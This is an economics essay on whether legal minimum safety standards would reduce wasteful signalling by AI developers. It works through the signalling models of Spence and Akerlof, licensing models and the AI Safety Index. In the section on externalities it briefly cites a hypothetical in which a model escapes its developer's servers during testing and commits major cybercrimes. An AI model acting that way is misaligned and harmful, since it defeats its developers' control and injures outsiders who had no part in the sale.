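# Minimum Safety Standards and Wasteful Signalling among AI Developers

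## Costly signals, minimum standards and visible safety at AI developers

In economics, a signal is a costly, visible action that someone takes partly to persuade others of a quality they cannot observe. Job applicants earn degrees, car dealers offer guarantees, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish the results of their safety tests. Some of this spending may be wasteful signalling, which produces neither quality nor information worth its price. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that signalling can waste resources, and other economists have shown that a minimum quality standard can help buyers who cannot judge quality. Together, these results suggest that a legal minimum for AI safety would stop developers from paying for displays that make nobody safer, though neither result shows this by itself. The effect would depend largely on what the law sets a minimum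 for.

### Hidden quality in a used car

The usual example of hidden quality is the used car, which George Akerlof analysed in 1970. The seller knows whether the car is sound, but the buyer does not. Suppose half the cars on a market are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and the other half are bad and worth $7,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $8,500. If the owners of good cars will not sell for less than $9,000, they withdraw, and only bad cars remain for sale. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, gives the general form of this argument.

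Now suppose the owners of good cars will accept $8,000. Every car sells, but a good one fetches $1,500 less than it is worth, so its owner would pay something to prove its quality. A three-year guarantee might cost that owner $500 in expected repairs and the owner of a bad car $3,500. If buyers pay $10,000 for a car with a guarantee and $7,000 for one without, the owner of a good car keeps $9,500 by offering a guarantee. The owner of a bad car would keep only $6,500, and so does better to sell without one. These sums leave out what the repairs are worth to the buyer. The seller is the sender, the guarantee is the signal, and the soundness of the car is the seller's type, meaning the sender's hidden quality. The buyer is the receiver, who reads the signal and rewards it.

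This outcome is a separating equilibrium. Different types choose different signals, so receivers can tell them apart, and nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. It depends on the guarantee costing one type much more than the other, a condition the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats as fundamental to Spence's theory.

Polish, by contrast, costs the same on any car. Suppose it costs $100, nobody offers guarantees, and buyers will pay only $7,000 for a dull car because they suspect it is a bad one. Every owner then polishes, sells at $8,500 and keeps $8,400. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same signal and receivers learn nothing from it. Pooling wastes $100 a car here, but it would be free if buyers ignored polish and nobody bothered with it.

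A separating equilibrium can also be wasteful. The quality gap, the $3,000 difference between a good car and a bad one, determines the reward for being recognised as the owner of a good car. Any guarantee that would cost the owner of a bad car more than $3,000 is enough to deter imitation. If ten-year guarantees have become customary, the owners of good cars pay more than they need to and buyers learn nothing extra.

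### What AI developers show, and to whom

For an AI developer, the type is how safe its systems and practices are. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers can't inspect this directly, just as they can't inspect aviation software. They add that, unlike the seller of a used car, the developer may not know its own type, because the behaviour of neural networks is hard to predict even for the people who build them. A developer can therefore sincerely signal that its systems are safe when they are not.

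These signals have several audiences. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect a good safety reputation to help a company attract talent and customers, and they name regulatory compliance as another motive for safety research. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, includes competitors in the audience and counts anything a company visibly does as a possible signal, intended or not. A narrower definition that covers only intended signals is more useful for studying waste, because a company spends nothing extra on a clue it reveals by accident.

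| Display | What outsiders see | Who might reward it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | A policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it will then apply | Regulators, large business customers, recruits who care about safety |
| Model report | Test results and known weaknesses of a new model | Business customers, regulators, journalists |
| Outside test | The findings of an evaluator to whom the developer gives access | Regulators, investors, business customers |
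| Research publication | Papers on how to build or check safer systems | Recruits, other researchers |
| Public pledge | A promise, for instance to pause development at some danger threshold | Legislators, employees, the public |

These displays differ in when the sender bears the cost. In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four cases. A public commitment to test models ties the sender's hands, because it costs little to make but the company incurs a high cost if it backs down. Large testing facilities are a sunk cost, which the sender bears from the start. Sustained verification is an installment cost, which the sender bears in the future. Investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost, which the sender bears up front and may partly recover.

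A pledge binds a developer only if somebody punishes the developer for retreating from it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers some evidence of how this works in practice. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as danger thresholds approached. The reviewers objected strongly, but Anthropic kept first place and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The index covers much besides pledges, so the ranks do not measure the penalty for retreating, but they do show that other factors outweighed any penalty for these two companies.

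At least 12 companies had safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as before that year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A typical clause commits the developer to adding security measures and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological or chemical weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain, partly because few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply and no standard audit exists. A careless developer can write a framework as cheaply as a careful one, because the expense comes from following it, which outsiders see much less of.

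Research papers are harder to classify. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% dealt with better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful to paying users. None dealt with risks from interactions between AI systems. A count of papers does not show whether a company funded the feedback work to improve its reputation or only its product.

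Some displays also reach people the sender did not want to inform. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access while defenders patched their systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from this episode and models a warning that proves to defenders that a danger is real but also lets a rival infer that the sender has made progress. The rival may then speed up. That hurts an advanced laboratory more than one with little to lose, so advanced laboratories withhold their findings more often. The harm to the sender therefore depends on its technical lead. A warning could separate careful developers from careless ones only if it hurt the careless ones more, and nothing in Ding's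 model makes it do so.

### The claim, and two kinds of floor

The argument for a legal minimum as a cure for waste has three steps:

1. Developers spend money to be seen as safe.
2. Part of that spending adds no safety.
3. A legal minimum lowers the reward for that part, so developers cut it.

AI developers presumably care about being seen as safe, but it is hard to say how much they spend on it, because the same test or paper often serves safety, reputation and the product at once. For example, a team that attacks its own model before release may produce an impressive appendix to the model report and also find faults that engineers then fix.

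There is fairly plentiful evidence that AI developers can look safer than they are, but it supports the argument about wasteful signalling less well than it first appears to. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies that present gains in general capability as safety progress, by reporting safety scores that rise with capability anyway. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Flattering benchmarks and reassuring speeches can mislead people, which is harmful, but they use very few resources. Any large waste would have to come from expensive displays, such as an evaluation that repeats an earlier one and changes no decision, or a research programme that recruits admire but no engineer uses. Such cases probably exist, but the number of hollow promises doesn't show how much they waste.

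The last step depends on the kind of floor, meaning a legal minimum that every covered firm must meet. A floor on quality applies to the hidden quality, such as the level of safety a developer achieves, while a floor on the signal applies to the visible action, such as publishing a document.

In the car market, a floor on quality might be an inspection law that forces owners to repair any car worth less than $9,000 before they sell it. This would shrink the quality gap from $3,000 to $1,000, so the owner of a good car would have less to gain by standing apart, and a much shorter guarantee would deter owners of bad cars from imitating them. A law that ordered every owner to polish would be a floor on the signal. It would leave the gap at $3,000 and make the $100 of waste compulsory, and owners of good cars would look for another way to distinguish themselves. The effect of compulsory guarantees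 would fall between those of the two laws, because bad cars are expensive to guarantee and some owners would repair or scrap theirs. A duty to publish can also raise quality when a bad result is embarrassing enough that the firm prefers to fix the fault.

Formal work on AI tends to assume a floor close to the inspection law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) defines regulation as a minimum constraint on firms' safety investment, although investment is strictly an input, since a firm can invest badly. Legislators have leaned towards requiring signals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several early laws with transparency requirements, including California's rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting. One practical reason is that an official can check in an afternoon whether a company has published a framework, whereas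 a floor on quality requires somebody to measure quality, which outsiders cannot see.

Lowering the reward for standing out can also discourage real improvements, because the hope of standing out motivates those as well as superficial polish. If customers and recruits come to treat every lawful developer as safe enough, a developer that had planned to go well beyond the minimum has less reason to do so.

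### Too much display and too little safety

Wasteful signalling is a problem of excessive display. People often confuse it with the problem of inadequate safety, which is behind much of the case for regulating AI. A company can have both problems at once, but they have different causes, and solving one may do nothing to solve the other.

Developers can neglect safety even when no signalling is involved. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which being first pays best. One company cuts its testing to move faster, and its rivals, now expected to rank lower, cut theirs to catch up. All of them end in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues then ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum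 standard. This argument supports minimum quality standards without relying on any claim about signalling.

Developers may also invest too little in safety when their customers can see how much they invest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is about a developer that sells access to its model to competing firms such as travel agencies, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies know how much the developer has invested in safety and will pay higher fees for a safer model. The developer may still invest too little, because it bargains with each agency separately and captures only part of what the extra safety is worth to them. The agencies would together pay for more safety, but they cannot do so through separate bargains. No one has anything to signal, because the agencies already know how much the developer has invested. Tsoy's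 analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks.

Those risks also affect people who are not customers. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger the driver and also pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase. A buyer with perfect information would pay extra for his own safety but perhaps little for theirs. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. It falls on someone outside the sale, so the price does not reflect it.

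In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applies the same division to AI. Bad advice from a chatbot harms the customer, who can switch supplier. A model that escapes from its developer's servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes harms people who may never have heard of the company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, argues that markets discipline developers far better for the first sort of accident than for the second, where most of the discipline has to come from liability.

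Liability, though, can take no more from a developer than its assets. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that does $200 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the owners can lose at most $20 billion, so their expected loss is only $20 million a year. A precaution that removes the risk but costs $50 million a year is therefore worthwhile for society but not for the owners. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists this inability to pay among four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules, along with the chance that victims never sue, the cost of administration, and who knows more about the risk. The chance of escaping suit is a serious concern with AI, since victims may struggle to trace a harm to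 a particular design choice.

A rule requiring the $50 million precaution would therefore be worth having even if every customer could easily see how safe the developer was and nobody spent money on display. It would also be worth having if spending on display did not change. But it is hard to know which precaution to require. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), regulation also fails to reduce risk by the right amount, because the regulator knows too little about the risks that each firm runs.

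## Spence's education market with a minimum requirement added

A safety rule may be worth having even if it does not reduce display. Working out whether it would also reduce display requires a model in which people spend money or effort to be recognised. The simplest is a numerical example about education in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973).

### Two groups of workers

An employer faces two groups of job applicants and cannot tell them apart. Low types would each produce goods worth 1, and high types goods worth 2. Anyone can get any amount of education, y. Its total cost in money, time and effort is y for a low type and y/2 for a high type. In this example, education makes nobody more productive.

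Suppose the employer thinks that only high types reach some level y*. He pays 2 to applicants who have reached it and 1 to everyone else. Each applicant then buys either nothing or exactly y*, because any other amount costs more without raising his pay. A low type keeps 1 by buying nothing and 2 − y* by buying y*, so he buys nothing if y* is above 1. A high type keeps 2 − y*/2 by buying y*, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. So at any level between 1 and 2 the groups separate, and the employer's belief turns out to be right, which gives him no reason to change it.

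Raising y* does not improve sorting. Each high type spends 0.55 on education when y* is 1.1 and 0.95 when it is 1.9, but the employer identifies everyone correctly in both cases. Even the 0.55 is wasteful here, because both groups do the same job and total output would be the same if the employer never learned who was who.

If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average product, 2 − q, where q is the share of low types. With equal numbers of each type, that is 1.5. Signalling leaves low types with 1 and high types with less than 1.5, because y* is above 1, so both would prefer a market without it. No applicant can bring that about alone, because the employer would assume that anyone who gave up education was a low type. High types gain from signalling when they are a small enough minority. If 80% of applicants are low types, the average wage is 1.2, while a high type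 who signals at y* = 1.1 is left with 1.45. The low types still lose more in total than the high types gain.

Spence also found pooling equilibria. If the employer treats anyone below y* as a low type and everyone else as average, all applicants get y* as long as it is below 1 − q. If the two groups are the same size, a requirement of just under 0.5 could persist even though the employer learns nothing from it. It could persist even if education cost both groups the same, as with the polish on the used cars. The economist David Autor, in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, ranks pooling with no education above every outcome in which anyone gets education, since output is the same and only the expense differs.

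### Which outcome to expect

With so many possible outcomes, it is hard to say what a law would change. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed narrowing them down with the intuitive criterion, a rule for what an employer should think of an applicant who does something unexpected.

Suppose the customary level is 1.6 and an applicant has 1.1. A low type could not gain from choosing 1.1 even if the employer took him for a high type, because he would keep 0.9 instead of 1. A high type would keep 1.45 instead of 1.2, so the employer should conclude that the applicant is a high type. The same reasoning rules out every level above 1, so y* falls to 1 or slightly more. It also rules out pooling. If everyone has no education and earns 1.5, a high type who buys 0.6 can reach 1.7, but a low type who did so would reach only 1.4. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) credit Cho and Kreps with the first complete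 game-theoretic analysis of Spence's model, and report that only the cheapest separating equilibrium passes Cho and Kreps's test.

Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, finds pooling less fragile under a rival test called undefeated equilibrium, which George Mailath and colleagues published in 1993. In this test, low types realise that the pooled wage will disappear once high types start to leave. Pooling then survives whenever high types prefer it to the cheapest separation. With Spence's numbers, they prefer it when they are the majority, because the pooled wage of 2 − q then exceeds the 1.5 they would keep by separating. If the two types are equally numerous, high types do equally well either way. The sums below mostly use equal numbers and assume separation.

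### A tax on the signal

Spence's own remedy for excessive signalling was a tax. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) derives it in a model where schooling both signals ability and raises productivity, and where people on average invest too much in schooling. The best tax charges a constant rate for each year of schooling, and the revenue funds a fixed subsidy for everyone. People with little schooling receive more in subsidy than they pay in tax, and people with a lot pay more than they receive. Average investment falls to what it would be without the signalling motive, but people of different ability still choose different amounts of schooling, so employers can still use schooling to infer ability.

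Spence did not apply the tax to his 1973 numbers, but they show why it works. If the government charges 1 for each unit of education, a unit costs a low type 2, so 0.5 units are enough to deter low types from copying high types. A high type then spends 0.25 in real effort, half as much as before, and pays 0.5 in tax. If the government shares the revenue equally among all workers, high types keep 1.5, as they did without the tax, and low types keep 1.25 instead of 1. The government has to measure only education, which everyone can see, and not workers' hidden quality.

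Making education harder would not have the same effect as the tax. If every unit took twice the effort, half as many units would be enough to deter low types, so high types would spend as much effort as before. Frankel and Kartik (2026) prove a general version of this in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* for a continuous range of types, provided that greater difficulty raises everyone's costs in the same proportion. The tax works because the government can hand the money back, whereas effort spent on harder education cannot be recovered.

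### A floor on the signal

Neither of these papers by Spence adds a compulsory minimum to the 1973 example. The 1981 paper contains a separate model of licensing, but in that model buyers misjudge quality and sellers send no signals. The calculations below extend Spence's numbers and are not his results.

Suppose the law makes every worker buy at least m units of education, where m is below 1. (At m = 1 a low type would spend his whole wage on education, and a stricter law could drive him out of work.) A low type already has to buy m units, so reaching y* would cost him only y* − m more and would raise his wage by 1. High types therefore have to buy 1 + m units to stop low types from copying them. The minimum raises everyone's education by m units, which costs each low type m and each high type m/2. With a minimum of 0.4, low types spend 0.4 instead of nothing and high types spend 0.7 instead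 of 0.5. If there are equal numbers of each type, average spending per worker more than doubles, from 0.25 to 0.55.

Workers would not all settle at the floor. If they did, the employer would pay each of them 2 − q, and a high type could do better by raising his education to m + q or slightly more. This would cost him an extra q/2 and raise his wage by q, leaving him q/2 better off. The same step would cost a low type q, leaving him no better off, so the employer can infer that only a high type would take it.

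With equal numbers of high and low types and a floor of 0.4, the first high types to leave the floor choose an education level of 0.9 and gain 0.25 each. As others follow, the wage at the floor falls towards 1, low types start to gain by copying 0.9, and high types have to move up to 1.4. Each high type then nets 1.3, the same as when everyone was at the floor, while each low type's net payoff has fallen from 1.1 to 0.6.

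High types who foresee this might stay at the floor, as undefeated equilibrium predicts when they are in the majority. Workers would then not compete above the floor. The floor itself would still be wasteful, because without the law the same workers would have pooled at zero education.

The increase for high types also depends on their starting level. If custom had already set that level at 1.6, a floor of 0.4 would not force them higher, since 1.4 is enough to deter low types from copying them. Only the low types would get more education.

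There is some evidence that minimum schooling requirements also raise the education of people they do not bind. Lang and Kropp (1986), in *Human Capital Versus Sorting*, found that American compulsory attendance laws raised enrolment in age groups that the laws did not directly affect. Signalling could explain this, if able pupils stay longer to distinguish themselves from those the law keeps in school. But there are other possible explanations. A pupil who has to stay until 16 may then be close enough to a diploma to find it worth finishing, and schooling may already have been becoming more popular in states that raised the leaving age.

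A legal maximum has the opposite effect on separation. Suppose nobody may buy more than 0.4 units. A low type would pay 0.4 to raise his wage by 1, so no permitted amount distinguishes high types. Spence describes a similar failure when education comes only in lumps of one unit or three, because one unit does not distinguish high types and three cost them too much. With equal numbers of each type and a maximum of 0.4, the employer pays everyone 1.5. If nobody buys education, low types gain 0.5 compared with the cheapest separation and high types lose nothing. But a useless custom of buying the full 0.4 could also arise. It would cost 0.3 per worker on average, compared with 0.25 under separation. Only a complete ban would rule out such a custom.

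### A floor on quality

A minimum quality requirement can reduce the reward for being recognised as a high type. Suppose a law raises each low type's output from 1 to 1 + f, perhaps by requiring better tools, and leaves high types at 2. The employer now pays 1 + f to workers without education, so being recognised as a high type adds only 1 − f to the wage. High types then need only 1 − f units of education to deter copying, and their signalling cost falls from 1/2 to (1 − f)/2. At f = 0.6, they get 0.4 units at a cost of 0.2.

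Each low type produces f more, and each high type saves f/2 on signalling. With equal numbers of each type, the floor is therefore worth having if it costs less than 1.5f per low type. If one ignored the effect on signalling, the limit would be f. At f = 0.6, the limit is 0.9 instead of 0.6. The saving matters most when low types are rare, because many high types then benefit for each low type who improves. If a fifth of workers are low types, the limit is 3f, and if four fifths are, it is only 1.125f. Low types would not make the improvement voluntarily, even if it were cheap, because the employer could not see it and would keep paying them 1.

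| Rule, with equal numbers of each type | Units bought by low and high types | A low type keeps | A high type keeps | Real signalling cost per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, cheapest separation | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Tax of 1 per unit, revenue shared equally | 0 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| Floor on the signal, 0.4 units | 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Maximum of 0.4 units, if nobody buys any | 0 and 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
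| Floor on quality, f = 0.6, before compliance costs | 0 and 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Who gains from the minimum requirement depends on the cost of compliance. If compliance costs 0.8 per low type and low types pay it themselves, each low type's payoff falls from 1 to 0.8, while each high type's still rises from 1.5 to 1.8. The total payoff rises slightly, but the law now looks like something high types would lobby for at their competitors' expense.

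The floor reduces the amount that high types spend, but they still give up half of what recognition is worth to them, 0.5 out of 1 before the floor and 0.2 out of 0.4 after it. In Frankel and Kartik's continuous model, the share that signalling uses up is β/(β + σ), where β is the percentage by which the reward rises when a sender appears 1% better, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the sender really is 1% better. In the textbook case both are 1, so the share is half. Scaling all rewards down leaves the share unchanged, but a larger cost advantage for high types reduces it, even without a floor. If education cost high types a quarter of what it cost low types, high types could separate for 0.25 instead of 0.5. For AI developers, this would mean safety tests that are much more expensive for a careless company to pass than for a careful one.

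A floor on quality could weaken that advantage. The calculations above assume that education remains just as hard for low types after the law makes them more productive. But a developer whose systems have become safer will probably find a safety test easier to pass. If a unit costs 1 divided by the sender's quality, a low type at 1.6 pays only 0.625 per unit, and high types have to buy 0.64 units instead of 0.4 to deter low types. Their signalling cost falls from 0.5 to 0.32, and the floor's maximum value drops from 0.9 to 0.78 per low type. Small improvements in quality save hardly anything on signals.

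Poor compliance also reduces the benefit. If low types achieve only a share v of the required improvement, the gap is 1 − vf, the high type's cost is (1 − vf)/2, and the floor is worth having only if it costs less than 1.5vf per low type. At f = 0.6 and v = 0.5, the gap is 0.7, each high type spends 0.35, and the cost limit is 0.45. A rule that costs 0.5 per low type would therefore be worth having with full compliance but not with half. The result is the same if half the low types comply fully and the rest ignore the law, provided employers cannot tell them apart and education costs both groups the same.

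These savings all assume that high types were separating before the floor was introduced. If everyone was already pooling without education, there is no signalling for a floor on quality to remove, and the floor is worth only f. If everyone was buying some useless minimum of education out of custom, the floor helps by lowering the largest such minimum that can persist, from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − f). With equal numbers of each type and f = 0.6, it falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

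### Prizes and reputations

The reward may not depend on the quality gap. A ministry that awards a single contract to whichever developer looks safest, for example, rewards rank. Frankel and Kartik apply their formula to contests of this kind. With one prize, N candidates, uniformly distributed types and σ equal to 1, signalling uses up (N − 1)/N of the surplus, or half with two candidates and four fifths with five. A minimum quality standard that did not change the contract's value would do little to shrink the reward, even if it brought the candidates much closer in quality.

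The example may also fit AI poorly because Spence restricted his analysis to markets with many signallers who appear too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. There are few leading AI developers, and they release models repeatedly. Buyers can learn from earlier releases, and a company with a good reputation would risk losing it by signalling dishonestly.

A minimum quality standard can reduce the premium buyers pay for a trustworthy seller in that setting too. In Shapiro's (1980) *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a seller with a good reputation could cut quality to the legal minimum, sell at the old price until buyers notice, and leave the market. For honesty to be worth more to the seller than cheating, the price of a good product must exceed its cost by r times the difference between that cost and the cost of the worst legal product, where r is roughly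 the interest rate over the time buyers take to notice. Suppose a good product costs 10 to make, the worst legal one costs 4 and r is 0.1. The premium is then 0.6. If a stricter law raises the cost of the worst legal product to 7, the premium falls to 0.3, because cheating saves less. Buyers who wanted the cheap product are worse off because it is now illegal. The premium is not wasted in the way useless education is, because it repays the seller for the period when it made good products but could charge only the price of bad ones.

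This result depends on no firm actually cheating. *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) adds random cost shocks that lead some firms to cheat on their reputations. A minimum standard can then raise the price of high-quality goods instead of lowering it.

### Signals that do some good

So far the signal has had no direct benefit. But a safety test may also find a fault that would have harmed people outside the sale, an external benefit of the kind Spence explicitly set aside in 1973. Suppose each unit of the signal gives third parties safety worth b. A unit costs a high type 1/2, so cutting it is a gain only if b is below 1/2. At f = 0.6, the floor on quality removes 0.6 units per high type and saves 0.3. Third parties lose 0.12 if b is 0.2, so the cut is still worthwhile, but they lose 0.48 if b is 0.8, which is more than the high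 types save. The floor may still be a good idea in that case because of its effect on low types, but the reduction in signalling is a net loss.

The same benefit can justify a minimum level of signalling. With equal numbers of low and high types, requiring one more unit from everyone costs 1 per low type and 1/2 per high type, or 0.75 on average, so it is worthwhile if b exceeds 0.75. When b is between 0.5 and 0.75, discouraging high types from signalling and requiring more from everyone are both mistakes. These results assume that a unit does as much good whichever developer does it, but tests at a careless developer might well find more faults, and so do more good if somebody then fixes them.

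Signals can also help the people who read them. Spence gave an example in 1981 with two jobs, where each type of worker is better at a different one. Suppose low types produce 1 in the simple job, high types produce 2 in the demanding job, and anyone in the wrong job produces g, which is less than 1. With equal numbers of each type and the education costs from 1973, the cheapest separation gives an average of 1.25 after signalling costs. Without signals, the best an employer can do is put everyone in the demanding job, for an average of 1 + g/2. Signalling is therefore worth its cost if g is below 0.5, that is, if putting people in the wrong jobs reduces output enough. A hospital has a similar matching problem if it wants a very reliable AI system to calculate drug doses but would accept an ordinary one for drafting letters.

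Perri studies a version of this problem in which both types do equally well in the simple job. He finds that when high types are rare, they signal and total welfare rises. When they are somewhat more common, they still signal, but total welfare falls. When they are more common still, everyone pools, and welfare is higher than it would be with signalling. He concludes that wasteful signalling does not look like the most likely outcome if matching people to jobs brings substantial gains.

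Signalling may also encourage useful investment. In the 1981 model behind the tax, net income at first rises as ability becomes more closely linked to the cost of schooling, because people who would benefit more from schooling then tend to get more of it. Spence concluded that some signalling is beneficial when schooling is productive, though the market produces too much of it. When schooling adds nothing to productivity, any signalling lowers net income. He also found that very able people who face high schooling costs may invest far too little. A small, careful developer that can't afford an elaborate testing programme might be in the same position.

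Another of Spence's 1981 examples has an equilibrium in which nobody overinvests. Everyone produces the same without education, but education helps high types more. Suppose a course raises a high type's output from 1 to 2 at a cost of 0.55, and a low type's from 1 to 1.4 at a cost of 1.1. Only high types should take it, and if employers pay 2 to graduates and 1 to everyone else, only high types do. Spence points out that such a market can also settle on an average wage for graduates, which may draw in low types. With these numbers, low types would stay away, because the course costs them 1.1 and could raise their wage by at most 1. A law that made the course compulsory would lose 0.7 on every low type, the cost of 1.1 minus the 0.4 gain in output.

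## Licensing and child care: minimum quality where buyers cannot judge it

Berk and van Binsbergen (2019) report in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* that 73 occupations required a licence in at least one American state in 1950, and that a 1969 government study counted more than 500. Spence discussed licensing in the same 1981 paper as his tax on schooling. A licence can show that someone has passed a test of competence or completed some training, and the authorities can revoke it if that person later does careless work. Spence's model deals only with keeping low quality out of the market.

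### Buyers who underrate differences in quality

In this model, a service of quality n is worth θn to a buyer, where θ is higher for buyers who care more about quality. But buyers perceive its quality as a + sn, so if s is 0.4, they notice only four tenths of any improvement. The constant a raises the perceived quality of every service equally, so it doesn't affect which one they choose. A hospital that ranks AI suppliers correctly but underestimates how much they differ would be such a buyer.

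Sellers can enter freely at every level of quality, so each price equals the seller's cost. Spence left the cost function general, but a simple one makes his result easier to follow. Suppose quality n costs n²/2, so that a further unit costs n, and buyers' values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A well-informed buyer would choose n = θ, where the next unit costs what it is worth to him. When s is 0.4, a buyer chooses only 0.4θ. Everybody buys too little quality, and the buyer who values it most gets 0.4 instead of 1.

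If the law bans anything below 0.2, buyers with θ above 0.5 are unaffected, because they already choose more than that. Those between 0.2 and 0.5 move closer to what suits them. Those below 0.2 used to buy too little and now have to buy too much. Among them, those above 0.125 are still better off, because the excess is smaller than the shortfall it replaced, but those below 0.125 are worse off.

Raising the floor a little further affects only the purchases of buyers already at the floor. The buyer with the highest θ among them, t, would have chosen the floor anyway, so the next unit of quality must cost what he thinks it is worth, which is st. Its true value averages t/2 across the group, because θ is spread evenly from zero. A higher floor is therefore worthwhile if t/2 exceeds st, which means s must be below 1/2.

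This comparison does not depend on the height of the floor, so the best policy is either no floor or one that binds on everyone. No floor is best if s is above 1/2. If s is below 1/2, the floor should rise past the point where it binds on everyone, until another unit of quality costs 1/2, the average buyer's valuation. In this example, that happens at a quality of 0.5. At s = 0.4, such a floor raises the average net benefit per buyer from 0.107 to 0.125, although it leaves 31% of buyers worse off. At s = 0.6, the same floor would lower the average from 0.140 to 0.128. With other distributions of θ, a floor that binds on only some buyers can be best.

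Sellers in this model do not signal, because prices only cover costs and a seller gains nothing from being recognised for quality. The floor therefore has no signalling to reduce. Spence did remark that sellers at the top of the market would want to inform buyers, because it would bring them more business. A floor might weaken that incentive by making information less valuable to buyers. At s = 0.4, perfect information would be worth 0.060 to the average buyer without a floor, but only 0.021 with the floor of 0.5. The narrower quality gap lowered the reward for education in Spence's labour market in much the same way. But information can also make the floor unnecessary. A campaign that raised s from 0.4 to 0.6 would do more good than the best floor if it cost less than 0.015 per buyer.

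A regulator would find it hard to choose between the two. To set the minimum correctly, it would need to know what every level of quality costs, how much buyers care about quality and how badly they misjudge it.

### Good sellers who leave

Buyers in Spence's model can rank services. In 1979, Hayne Leland analysed markets where buyers cannot do this, so every seller gets the same price. According to a summary of the model on the blog Healthcare Economist, that price reflects average quality, and sellers leave if they could earn more elsewhere. Leland assumed that better sellers have better alternatives, so the best leave first.

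Suppose there is one potential seller at each level of quality from 0 to 100, and a seller of quality q could earn q²/100 dollars elsewhere. The price in dollars equals the average quality on the market plus 50, minus the number of sellers, because the price must fall to attract more buyers. Without a minimum quality standard, sellers up to quality 50 stay in the market. Their average quality is 25 and the price is $25, which is exactly what the seller of quality 50 could earn elsewhere. A minimum of 20 removes the worst sellers and raises the average quality. This raises the price and brings in better sellers, up to quality 68.

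| Floor | Quality on sale | Price | Buyers' total gain | Sellers' total gain | Combined gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 to 50 | $25 | $1,250 | $830 | $2,080 |
| 20 | 20 to 68 | $46 | $1,150 | $1,190 | $2,340 |
| 35 | 35 to 79 | $63 | $980 | $1,270 | $2,250 |

The combined gain is highest with a floor of about 21, but sellers as a group do best with a floor of about 35. A higher floor leaves fewer sellers, and that scarcity alone lets those who remain charge more. Leland warned that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

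Buyers lose from both floors in the table, but this result depends on how much they care about quality. If they gave average quality twice the weight, and the market without a floor was otherwise the same, a floor of 20 would attract more good sellers than it removed. The number of sellers would rise from 50 to 61, and buyers' gains would rise from $1,250 to about $1,840, even though the price rose to $65. Leland found floors most useful where buyers are sensitive to quality, a higher price does not put many of them off, and extra quality is cheap to provide. He also accepted that certification, which informs buyers without banning any sellers, would probably be better if it were affordable.

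Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirms that markets of this kind tend to deteriorate but disputes the remedy. He considers sellers whose opportunity costs fall as their quality rises, so that a low price drives out the worst sellers first. In this case, he finds that quality is not generally undersupplied and licensing is not always desirable. The disagreement is about whether the best sellers also have the best alternatives, which can differ between trades. Metzger adds that requiring a minimum level of education may or may not be desirable, even when education reveals ability.

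### When the inspector cannot see quality either

Leland assumes that the regulator knows every seller's quality. Chambers and Weiss (1990) drop that assumption in *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*. Their example is oranges, whose quality nobody knows until someone eats them. No inspector or court can verify the quality, and good oranges cost more to grow. They prove that under these conditions a minimum standard is never part of the best feasible policy.

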